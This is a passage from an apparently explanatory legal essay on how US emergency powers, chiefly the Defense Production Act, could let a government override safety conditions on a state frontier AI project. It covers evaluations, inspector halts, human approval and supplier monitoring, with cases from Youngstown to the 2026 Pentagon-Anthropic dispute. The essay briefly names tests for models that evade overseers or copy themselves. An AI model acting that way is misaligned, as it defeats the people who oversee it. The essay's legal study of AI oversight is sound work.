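# Emergency powers that could override safety conditions on a state AI project

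## Safety conditions on a state AI project and the ways an emergency can remove them

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government gains, or may use more widely, once a war, an emergency or a defence need arises. In the United States, Congress has written most of them into statutes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a president declares an emergency, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Other powers become available in wartime, and presidents have claimed a few more directly from the Constitution. All of these powers are meant to let the executive act faster than Congress can legislate, which puts them in tension with any law that Congress passed in normal times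 to slow the executive down.

A law of that kind might one day govern a state AI project, meaning a programme to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) that a national government owns, directs or controls. The project could run in a government laboratory or inside companies that take direction from officials. The Manhattan Project combined the two, with the Army directing it and the chemical company DuPont building and running the plutonium works at Hanford. People disagree about whether the United States should do anything similar with AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of private hands. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he says every major technological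 revolution eventually produces calls for central management or public ownership.

Suppose that the project goes ahead and that Congress agrees to it on terms. A safety condition is one of those terms: a legal requirement that the project must meet, such as passing an evaluation before anyone trains a system further. (An evaluation is a structured test, for instance of whether a system can help to make a biological weapon or will evade its overseers.)

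### The example statute

An invented law makes it possible to test each emergency power against the same text. The example statute applies to any federal body that trains a frontier system or directs a company to train one, and to the companies that supply it. It has four conditions:

1. The project may not train a system further, or deploy it, until the system has passed specified evaluations.
2. An independent inspector, who stands outside the project's chain of command, may order a halt.
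3. A named human must give approval before a system controls weapons or critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.
4. Private suppliers must keep specified safeguards in place, such as monitoring of what a model does and limits on what it will help with.

In this basic form the statute contains nothing about emergencies. It has no waiver, no expiry date and no clause on how it relates to other laws.

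Suppose intelligence reports suggest that a rival country is close to a breakthrough. The project's newest system has just failed an evaluation and the inspector has ordered a halt, but the president wants training to continue. Conditions 1 to 3 restrain the government itself, while condition 4 restrains companies. The difference matters because several of the best-known emergency powers are powers over private parties. A president who orders a supplier to remove its safeguards is using that sort of power for roughly its usual purpose. To skip an evaluation, the president needs release from a duty that Congress laid on the government, and it is not obvious that authority to command industry can provide that release.

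### Who can undo a condition

The same four conditions could appear in a voluntary pledge, an executive order, a contract or a statute, and that choice would affect how easily they could be removed.

A company can abandon a voluntary pledge at any time. It may face penalties under consumer-protection law if it misleads the public about its practices, but otherwise it mostly risks harm to its reputation.

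An executive order binds the agencies under the president, but any president can revoke it with another order, without anyone else's agreement. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on his first day back in office (Mondaq, 2026).

Safeguards in a contract are somewhat harder to remove, because the supplier can refuse to amend it. However, the government usually keeps the right to end a contract for its own convenience and can then look for a more willing supplier. If both sides want a safeguard gone, they can drop it without asking Congress, and the people whom an unsafe system might harm can rarely enforce the contract because they are not parties to it.

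Repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house over a veto. Congress can also leave a condition in law but withhold the money needed to enforce it, for example by denying funds to the inspector's office. A president cannot repeal a statute alone, but may be able to stop it from binding in practice. Any executive act with that result is an override.

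### Four routes of override

The routes differ mainly in what the executive has to claim.

The most modest claim is that the law itself permits the act. A waiver is a power, written into a law, to release someone from one of its requirements. If Congress added a sentence to the example statute that let the president suspend evaluations for 90 days after finding that national security required it, the president could make that finding and continue training without breaking the law. The argument would then be about how the law defines who may make the finding, what they must find, how long the release lasts and whether Congress must be told. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons already has a comparable waiver for urgent military need.

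Displacement relies on a different statute. Say the president uses the DPA to order a supplier to deliver a model without the safeguards in condition 4. The supplier now faces two federal commands that contradict each other. Courts try first to read the two laws so that both can stand, since they are reluctant to conclude that Congress repealed something without saying so. Where that fails, they tend to prefer the more specific law, or the later one. These preferences can conflict. The example statute is more specific about AI safeguards than the DPA is, but Congress has to renew the DPA from time to time, and a president's lawyers could argue that a renewal after the example statute's passage makes the DPA the later law. (It is not a strong argument, because a bare renewal shows little about what Congress meant to do to AI safeguards.)

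When a president disregards a condition on a constitutional claim, the president's lawyers need no statute. They concede that the condition forbids the act but argue that Congress had no power to impose it. For condition 3, they would probably invoke the president's role as commander in chief and argue that the president decides when to field a weapon in wartime, so Congress cannot make that decision wait for another official's approval. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding on itself, can make the claim in a document that outsiders do not see for years.

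A government can disable a safety condition without any legal argument by leaving it in law and not enforcing it. For example, the president could leave the inspector's post vacant, or the project's staff could carry on after a failed evaluation while the attorney general does nothing. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they may not review an agency's decision not to act against someone else's violation. That presumption would help a government that ignored a supplier's breach of condition 4. It would give less protection to a project that breached its own duty under condition 1, but someone with a right to sue would still have to discover the breach and go to court, and discovering it may be the harder step if the project is classified.

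A president can take several routes at once, and lawyers often argue in the alternative that a statute allows the act or, if it does not, that the Constitution does.

### The steel seizure case

The usual starting point for displacement and disregard is the steel seizure case. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike. President Truman feared for the supply of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have asked a court to delay a strike for 80 days. Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power when it wrote that act. The DPA already allowed the government to take property, but the government's lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. Truman relied on his constitutional powers instead.

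The companies sued, and on 2 June 1952, eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The mills went back to their owners, and the union struck for more than seven weeks.

Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court, but lawyers now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which the Court later adopted as its framework. Jackson sorted presidential acts into three groups according to what Congress had done. When the president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress, presidential power is at its greatest, because it includes everything that Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on abstract theory. When the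 president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president can win only if the Constitution gives the president the power and leaves Congress no say. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group.

A president who kept training after a failed evaluation, and cited only the emergency as justification, would also fall into Jackson's weakest category. The president could still win. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court let the executive ignore a statute about how passports record a birth in Jerusalem, because the president alone has the power to recognize foreign sovereigns. But the legal position would be weak, so the president's lawyers would look hard for a statute that could pass as permission. If a court accepted one, the same act would fall into Jackson's strongest category. Most of the legal argument about emergency powers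 and safety conditions is about whether a court should accept such a statute.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear wording from Congress before they accept that a statute gives the executive a vast power. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It matters here because the main emergency statutes are broadly worded and were written decades before frontier AI.

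### What binds federal AI work in December 2026

No statute known to be in force in early December 2026 attaches safety conditions of this kind to a federal frontier project. The year's two most prominent federal measures, an executive order and a pledge, both concern private companies' models.

President Trump signed the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The period was 90 days in an earlier outline, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

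Section 3(c) of the order provides only that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, which is narrower than Defense One's report that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing on AI products. Section 5 preserves any authority agencies already have by law, so the order does not reduce the powers in the DPA or the other emergency statutes. The order also gives nobody a right to sue if the government ignores it.

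The pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It has four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duty. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The external auditor is the accord's closest equivalent to the inspector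 in condition 2, but the company hires the auditor, and the auditor's task is to assess controls, which falls far short of a power to stop a training run.

Bills contain closer parallels. Condition 3 resembles a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence authorisation bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Civilian AI bills had moved more slowly. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

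Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious proposals on frontier AI as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That description is hard to reconcile with the June order. If officials do delay releases, they must be relying on some other authority or on persuasion.

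The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, is the closest to the example statute. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment, and the regulator could require specified levels of human oversight. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. A power to halt is unusual for an emergency power. It would work better on a private developer than on a state AI project, because the president can dismiss the commerce secretary, who could hardly keep a halt in force against the president's wishes. For that reason, the example statute gives the power to an independent inspector.

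## How the Defense Production Act compels companies

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to equip the country for the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) reports in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) that three of the act's seven original titles remain. Title III offers companies loans, guarantees and purchase commitments, on terms that a declared national emergency can loosen. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions. Title I lets the president make companies take government orders and perform them first. A president who wanted a supplier to drop the safeguards in condition 4 would probably start with Title I.

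### The finding

Section 101 of the act (50 U.S.C. 4511, *Priority in contracts and orders*) lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts and give them priority over all others. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. To use either power, the president need only deem it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

That test does not require a war or a declared emergency. Section 101 instructs agencies to write rules for using the powers in "nonemergency conditions", and the Defense Department uses them routinely in ordinary procurement. The act's definition of national defence includes military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. In 2022 President Biden applied section 101 to the ingredients of infant formula. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects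 to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense", chiefly because presidents of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries. A frontier AI project with a military purpose would fit even a narrow definition.

A second finding, which is harder to make, is that a material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. Section 101(b) requires this finding only when the president uses the Title I powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) instead describes it as a condition on all use of Title I.

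The amendment history supports the narrow reading. In 1953 Congress kept the powers for defence production but largely withdrew them from the civilian market, except during severe shortages. The government would therefore need a finding of scarcity to ration AI chips across the whole economy, but not to order one developer to serve the state AI project.

### Who may use the powers

Presidents have delegated most of this authority. Executive Order 13603, signed by President Obama in 2012 (reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Civilian personnel*), divides the Title I authority among six departments. The Agriculture Department handles food, for example, and the Defense Department handles only water. The Commerce Department handles everything the order does not assign elsewhere, which would include AI models and most computing equipment. Commerce authorises other agencies, including the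 Defense Department, to place priority orders.

Each order must support a programme that a cabinet secretary has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate for national defence. The defence secretary makes this determination for military programmes. Only the civilian-market finding requires the president's personal approval.

*Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, stresses that the 2012 order is a standing framework, not an emergency measure. An order President Trump signed in March 2026 confirmed that agency heads may use their delegated powers without first making a recommendation to the president. The first step against a supplier's safeguards could therefore be a clause in a procurement contract, with no public announcement from the White House.

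### Rated orders and the grounds for refusal

A rated order is an ordinary purchase order or contract with a priority rating. *Authority* and the sections that follow it in the Code of Federal Regulations also require a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is certified for national defence use. Of the two rating levels, DX takes precedence over DO, and both take precedence over unrated work. The recipient must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for a model could also bind the cloud company whose computers run it.

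A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the government can shorten this to 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, or six hours if it has already occurred.

The company must reject an order that it cannot fill by the date given, or that would delay earlier orders of equal or higher rating, but it must then offer the earliest date it can manage. It may also choose to reject an order in five cases:

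- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer, if it is not the federal government, makes the item itself.
- Acceptance would violate another Commerce Department rule or order under the DPA or the Selective Service Act and related statutes.

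The regulation's grounds for refusing a rated order do not include conflict with another statute. A supplier that received such an order for a model without monitoring therefore could not simply cite condition 4 as a ground for refusal.

The supplier would have to fit its objection under another ground. The second is probably the best fit, because a company that has only ever sold the model with safeguards can argue that it does not supply a version without them. The government would reply that the model is the same item with some features turned off. The supplier could also cite its usage policy as a regular term of sale. That argument would be weaker if the supplier had already relaxed the policy for another customer, since the regulation forbids less favourable terms for rated orders than for comparable unrated ones. The third ground might work for a model that a developer uses only internally.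 However, all five grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department that administers the system can remove them.

The other procedures offer little help either. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a company to notify Commerce if one DPA duty prevents it from meeting another, but has no similar rule for duties under other laws. A company can request an exception on the grounds that complying would cause exceptional hardship or be contrary to the intent of the DPA. Commerce has 25 working days to respond. The company must keep complying in the meantime unless Commerce grants relief in writing, so the project could have had the model for weeks by the time Commerce responds.

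A supplier could still argue in court that no regulation can require what a federal statute forbids. It might also argue that section 101 applies only to a person the president finds "capable" of performing the order, and that no company is capable of an illegal delivery. The first argument is stronger, because "capable" more naturally refers to technical ability.

### Allocation

The allocation power is worded more loosely. It covers materials, services and facilities, and the president decides how and how far to allocate them, and may do so "upon such conditions" as seem necessary or appropriate for national defence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires a company to accept and comply with every allocation order it receives, unless an exception in the same section applies.

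A state AI project could use this power to claim computing capacity for training, for example by having Commerce reserve part of a private data centre. Doing so would not excuse the project from condition 1.

It is harder to say whether the president could allocate a model on the condition that its developer remove the safeguards. Read literally, "upon such conditions" could cover this. But allocation ordinarily means deciding who gets a limited supply, so the conditions would concern matters such as quantity, destination and use rather than the product's design. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power this way in April 2020, when it restricted exports of certain masks and gloves to keep them in the country. The major questions doctrine would give a court another reason to reject the literal reading, because that reading would let the president rewrite the safety features of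 almost anything the armed forces buy.

### Penalties and carve-outs

A person who wilfully disobeys a Title I order can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Section 103 sets these penalties, which have not changed since 1950. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, although general federal sentencing law allows larger ones for companies. The threat of prison may matter more to its executives. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, the government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would be in contempt of court.

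Congress has partly or wholly excluded a few subjects from Title I. Section 104, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*, bars wage and price controls unless Congress first authorises them by joint resolution. It also stops the government from forcing a private person to help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president, or a cabinet-level designee, authorises it. President Obama delegated that decision to the defence secretary.

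Under the second carve-out, a contracting officer alone could not compel an AI supplier to deliver a model without its limits on biological weapons work if the project wanted to use it for such work. But the carve-out only moves that decision up to the cabinet. The rule on price controls is a stronger precedent for protecting a safety condition because it requires a vote of Congress.

### Immunity for companies that comply

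Section 707 (50 U.S.C. 4557) protects companies that obey. Nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a DPA rule, regulation or order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection against claims* repeats this protection for rated orders.

Suppose a rated order expressly calls for a model without monitoring. The supplier complies, someone uses the model to attack a hospital, and the victims sue. A regulator also seeks a fine for breach of condition 4. Read literally, section 707 would defeat both claims, because it is not limited to penalties under the DPA itself. The next section of the act supports this reading by providing that the DPA gives no immunity under the antitrust laws, with one exception for voluntary agreements. Congress would have had less need to say this if section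 707 never protected companies from liability under other statutes.

The immunity would not stop a court from ordering the supplier to restore the safeguards, because an injunction is neither damages nor a penalty. The immunity also depends on what caused the breach. If the order only demanded fast delivery, and the supplier removed the monitoring to save time, the link between the breach and compliance would be weak, although the supplier could argue that the word "indirectly" in the immunity provision covers it.

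Courts have accepted the defence for late delivery, the ordinary case. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the Fifth Circuit applied it to a manufacturer that delivered airliners late because military work took priority during the Vietnam War. Whether the defence covers injuries from defective products is more contested. *Defending the Producers*, an article for defence lawyers, argues that section 707 should cover them "contrary to some interpretations". In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case brought by manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange, the Supreme Court held that the section gives immunity but no right to reimbursement, so a company that pays to settle a claim cannot recover the money from the government.

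A supplier would therefore probably escape fines and damages if the order named the safeguard to be removed. It would also have little financial reason to challenge the order, because the protection applies even if the order is found unlawful. A supplier that disliked condition 4 might even ask for such an order.

### Whether the act displaces other statutes

Section 101 has no clause that overrides other laws. Congress wrote such clauses elsewhere in the DPA when it wanted them. Section 703, for example, lets agencies hire staff "without regard to" certain named civil-service rules. An energy provision in section 101(c) applies notwithstanding the rest of the DPA, but it does not override any other act. Section 707 removes some of the consequences of breaking another law, but not the duty to obey it.

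Title I also does not release a federal agency from duties Congress has imposed on it, so conditions 1 to 3 would still bind the project. The project could not avoid condition 1 by sending a rated order to a company, because the example statute also covers training that a federal body directs a company to do.

In practice, condition 2 would be less secure where a company runs the data centre. Suppose the inspector orders a halt while Commerce insists that the company perform a rated order. The company can claim immunity from damages and penalties if it obeys Commerce, but obeying the inspector risks prosecution by an attorney general who controls all litigation under the DPA. Many companies would therefore keep training until a court ordered them to stop.

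### The meatpacking order

The closest test of the DPA against safety rules came early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By late April 2020, outbreaks had closed or slowed many large meatpacking plants, in some cases after state or local officials intervened. President Trump signed Executive Order 13917 on 28 April. He found that meat and poultry met the civilian-market test in section 101(b) and delegated Title I powers over the food supply chain to the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue. Perdue was to take "all appropriate action" to keep processors running, consistent with guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

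The order's text did not command any plant to do anything or waive any safety law, although news reports often described it as an order to keep the plants open. Officials had to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", and the guidance consisted of recommendations on matters such as distancing and screening, which created no new legal duties.

Plants nevertheless reopened. On the day of the order, the Labor Department announced that nothing in the guidance allowed state or local authorities to close a plant, and it promised leniency to employers who tried in good faith to follow the recommendations. A week later, Perdue wrote to governors and companies, urging closed plants to resume work and mentioning possible further action under the DPA. On 8 May his department listed 14 plants that had reopened or were about to, though he had not issued a DPA order to any of them.

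Federal workplace-safety law remained in force, but OSHA enforced it lightly. In September 2020 it cited two large processors for failing to protect workers from the virus, and proposed fines of $13,494 for Smithfield and $15,615 for JBS.

Courts differed on how much the order changed. In May 2020 a federal judge in Missouri dismissed a suit by workers who wanted better protection at a Smithfield plant, partly because he thought the order and the guidance left the matter to federal agencies. Later rulings gave the order less weight. Workers who caught COVID-19 at Tyson Foods plants, and relatives of workers who died, sued the company in Iowa and Texas. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court under a statute for defendants who act under a federal officer. The Eighth Circuit refused in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), where most of the infections preceded the order. The Fifth Circuit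 also refused in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), finding that the government had strongly encouraged Tyson to stay open but had never required it to.

These two appeals decided which courts should hear the claims and did not rule on section 707. But if courts applied the same reasoning, that encouragement is not direction, an AI supplier that removed its safeguards after a telephone call from the White House would struggle to show that it was complying with an order.

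The meatpackers had wanted legal cover. A House subcommittee reported in 2022 that the industry had lobbied for the order and that Tyson's legal department had prepared an early draft. The example statute differs in that Condition 4 is itself federal law and would be harder to displace than the plant closures, which rested on state and local authority that must yield to valid federal law. But the plants reopened without a court deciding whether the DPA had displaced that authority, and a supplier and a president who both wanted to remove a safeguard could also do so without a court ruling.

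### Expiry and renewal

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has reauthorised its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, usually for a few years at a time. The act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it in November with an extension to 30 January 2026. The annual defence authorisation act then extended it to 30 September. The current expiry date appears to be 11 December 2026. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a September stopgap extended a law on sharing information about cyber threats to the same date. Without another extension, the government would lose the power to place new rated orders under Title I after 11 December.

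Four sections of the Act never expire: the carve-outs in section 104, the immunity in section 707, the rules for voluntary agreements between companies in section 708, and the review of foreign investment in section 721. A separate 1975 law also preserves the president's power to allocate materials, equipment and services to maximise domestic energy supplies, which could help a project short of electricity.

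A lapse of the DPA would give a safety condition only modest protection. Under the DPA's termination clause, contracts and other obligations made before the lapse continue, so a supplier could not assume that an existing rated order had ended. The government can also set priorities under the Selective Service Act. The first President Bush delegated that power in January 1991, during an earlier lapse of the DPA and days before the air war against Iraq.

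The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August. The bill would extend the DPA to September 2031 and tie Title I to a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. According to CRS, this could limit all Title I orders.

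The limit may be narrower than that. In June, Representative Warren Davidson offered an amendment of the same name to the defence authorisation bill. Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) puts the emergency requirement inside section 101(b), next to the finding on scarcity. The requirement would therefore restrict only control of the civilian market, and the government could still send a rated order to a single AI supplier without an emergency.

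Even if the requirement covered all of Title I, it would restrain a president very little. The president can declare a national emergency without a vote of Congress, and could do so on the same day as the order. An existing declaration might also serve. For example, President Trump could cite the energy emergency he declared in January 2025 for orders to supply a data centre with power. The requirement would restrain officials acting on delegated authority slightly more, because they would have to cite a declaration the president had made publicly.

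Davidson's text would also narrow the ordinary trigger by deleting "or appropriate", so that an order would have to be necessary for national defence. The president would still decide whether it was. The text would raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

Another clause would let agencies that hold delegated Title I powers "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies, which would help a president who wanted to weaken safety conditions. The clause mentions regulations and not statutes, so it should not affect requirements written into the example statute itself. But condition 1 refers to "specified evaluations", and Congress might well let an agency specify them by regulation. If AI counted as a critical technology, the government could then argue that it may waive the tests even though the statute still requires passing them.

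## The Defense Production Act applied to AI, from the 2023 order to the 2026 Pentagon ultimatum

In 2023 President Biden used the DPA to make AI developers report on the safety of their models. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use it for the opposite purpose, to make one developer, Anthropic, drop restrictions on how the armed forces could use its models. No court has ruled on either action.

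### The reporting duty of 2023

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on section 705 in Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. It also covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey manufacturers. The order did not use the powers in Title I, but wilful refusal to answer under section 705 carries the same penalties as disobeying a Title I order.

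The order told Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which broadly meant large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. A developer had to report:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against intruders;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), and how the company secured them;
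- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the last item covered any tests the company had run for certain dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, exploiting software flaws or copying itself.

Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and capacity. A cluster counted if its machines shared a data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10²⁶ operations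 in about 12 days, but real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum and would take longer.

Commerce began with a pilot survey in early 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would require a company to report every quarter if it had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second, and expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

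Developers had to report their test results, but their models did not have to pass, and training could continue even if the results were bad. Condition 1 goes much further, and section 705 could not support it, because a power to obtain information does not include a power to stop work.

Republicans nonetheless called the order "overreach", according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The legal objection was that section 705 covers information the government needs to administer the DPA, and that safety tests of a commercial chatbot have little to do with defence production. The order's defenders could answer that the armed forces buy such models, and that officials cannot judge whether industry can supply reliable AI without knowing how the models perform. That argument justifies an occasional study of the industry better than a permanent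 duty to report every quarter. When President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, no court had ruled on the question and Commerce had not finished its rule.

One signature was enough to end the duty because Congress had allowed, but not required, the president to collect the information. A finished regulation would have lasted a little longer, but a determined administration could probably have repealed it within months. The DPA exempts its regulations from the general statute on rulemaking and normally requires only 30 days for public comment. If condition 1 rested on the DPA alone, a president could end it in the same way without declaring an emergency.

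### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for Pentagon work allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

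In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts within 180 days.

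Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, and shut it out of defence work. The Pentagon might instead use the DPA to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Rozenshtein points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national defence and the second that it is indispensable.

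Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, though departments that needed time to switch had up to six months. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day. No DPA order followed. Trump came closest to one when he warned that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help during the changeover.

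There is little sign that the DPA threat changed anyone's behaviour in this dispute. Anthropic did not give way, and other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### Changing the contract

The DPA's reach depends on what the government demands. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, distinguishes two possible demands. The Pentagon might want the existing model without the contractual restrictions, or it might want Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer resists certain tasks.

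On the first demand, the government would argue that it was ordering the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, and changing only a term of sale. Commerce can take away the supplier's right to insist on its regular terms, and the phrase "upon such conditions" in the allocation power could cover the change. The court's later findings support this argument. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so removing them would not have altered the software.

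Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, that it offers unrestricted Claude to nobody, and that the DPA does not clearly let the government order a product a company does not supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, notes that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency have claimed that power. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to grant it clearly, and did not. The two restrictions had also applied to the Pentagon from the start of the contract, which helps Anthropic because it makes them look like regular terms of sale.

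Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the DPA applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. That seems right for a change that leaves the model untouched, but courts have had few chances to interpret the power because presidents have barely used it since the Korean War.

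Bullock expected that a company in Anthropic's position would comply under protest, since refusal can be a crime, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days, which would be soon enough to restore a contract term. It might be too late for a technical safeguard, because the project could already have its own copy of a model with the safeguard removed.

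### Forced retraining

An order to retrain Claude would have been much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, so Baker's objection is stronger here. The government's best reply is that retraining counts as a service under the DPA, because the act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology items. Rozenshtein leaves open whether courts would agree. One obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which figured in the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against the president's emergency tariffs.

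The nearest precedents date from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple help it unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders necessary to exercise their other powers. In a drug case in Brooklyn, a magistrate judge refused because the government was seeking authority "that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein sees the episode as a sign that courts may be reluctant to force a company to build something that conflicts with its own product.

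The Brooklyn ruling is weak support for that conclusion, because Apple could already extract data from the older phone without writing new software. The dispute over a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers is closer to forced retraining, since the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would disable security features. A magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help, but the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the court ruled on Apple's objections. The government would also have a firmer legal basis against an AI developer than it had against Apple, because Congress wrote the DPA to compel companies, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other powers.

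Anthropic could also have made a First Amendment argument. If a developer's decisions about how a model responds are editorial choices, then an order to retrain the model to help with autonomous weapons forces the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far the principle extends. The argument looks weaker for a model that only military staff use on a classified network, where few people would mistake its output for the company's opinion. It also would not protect a safeguard that the supplier was willing to remove.

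### The same demands under the example statute

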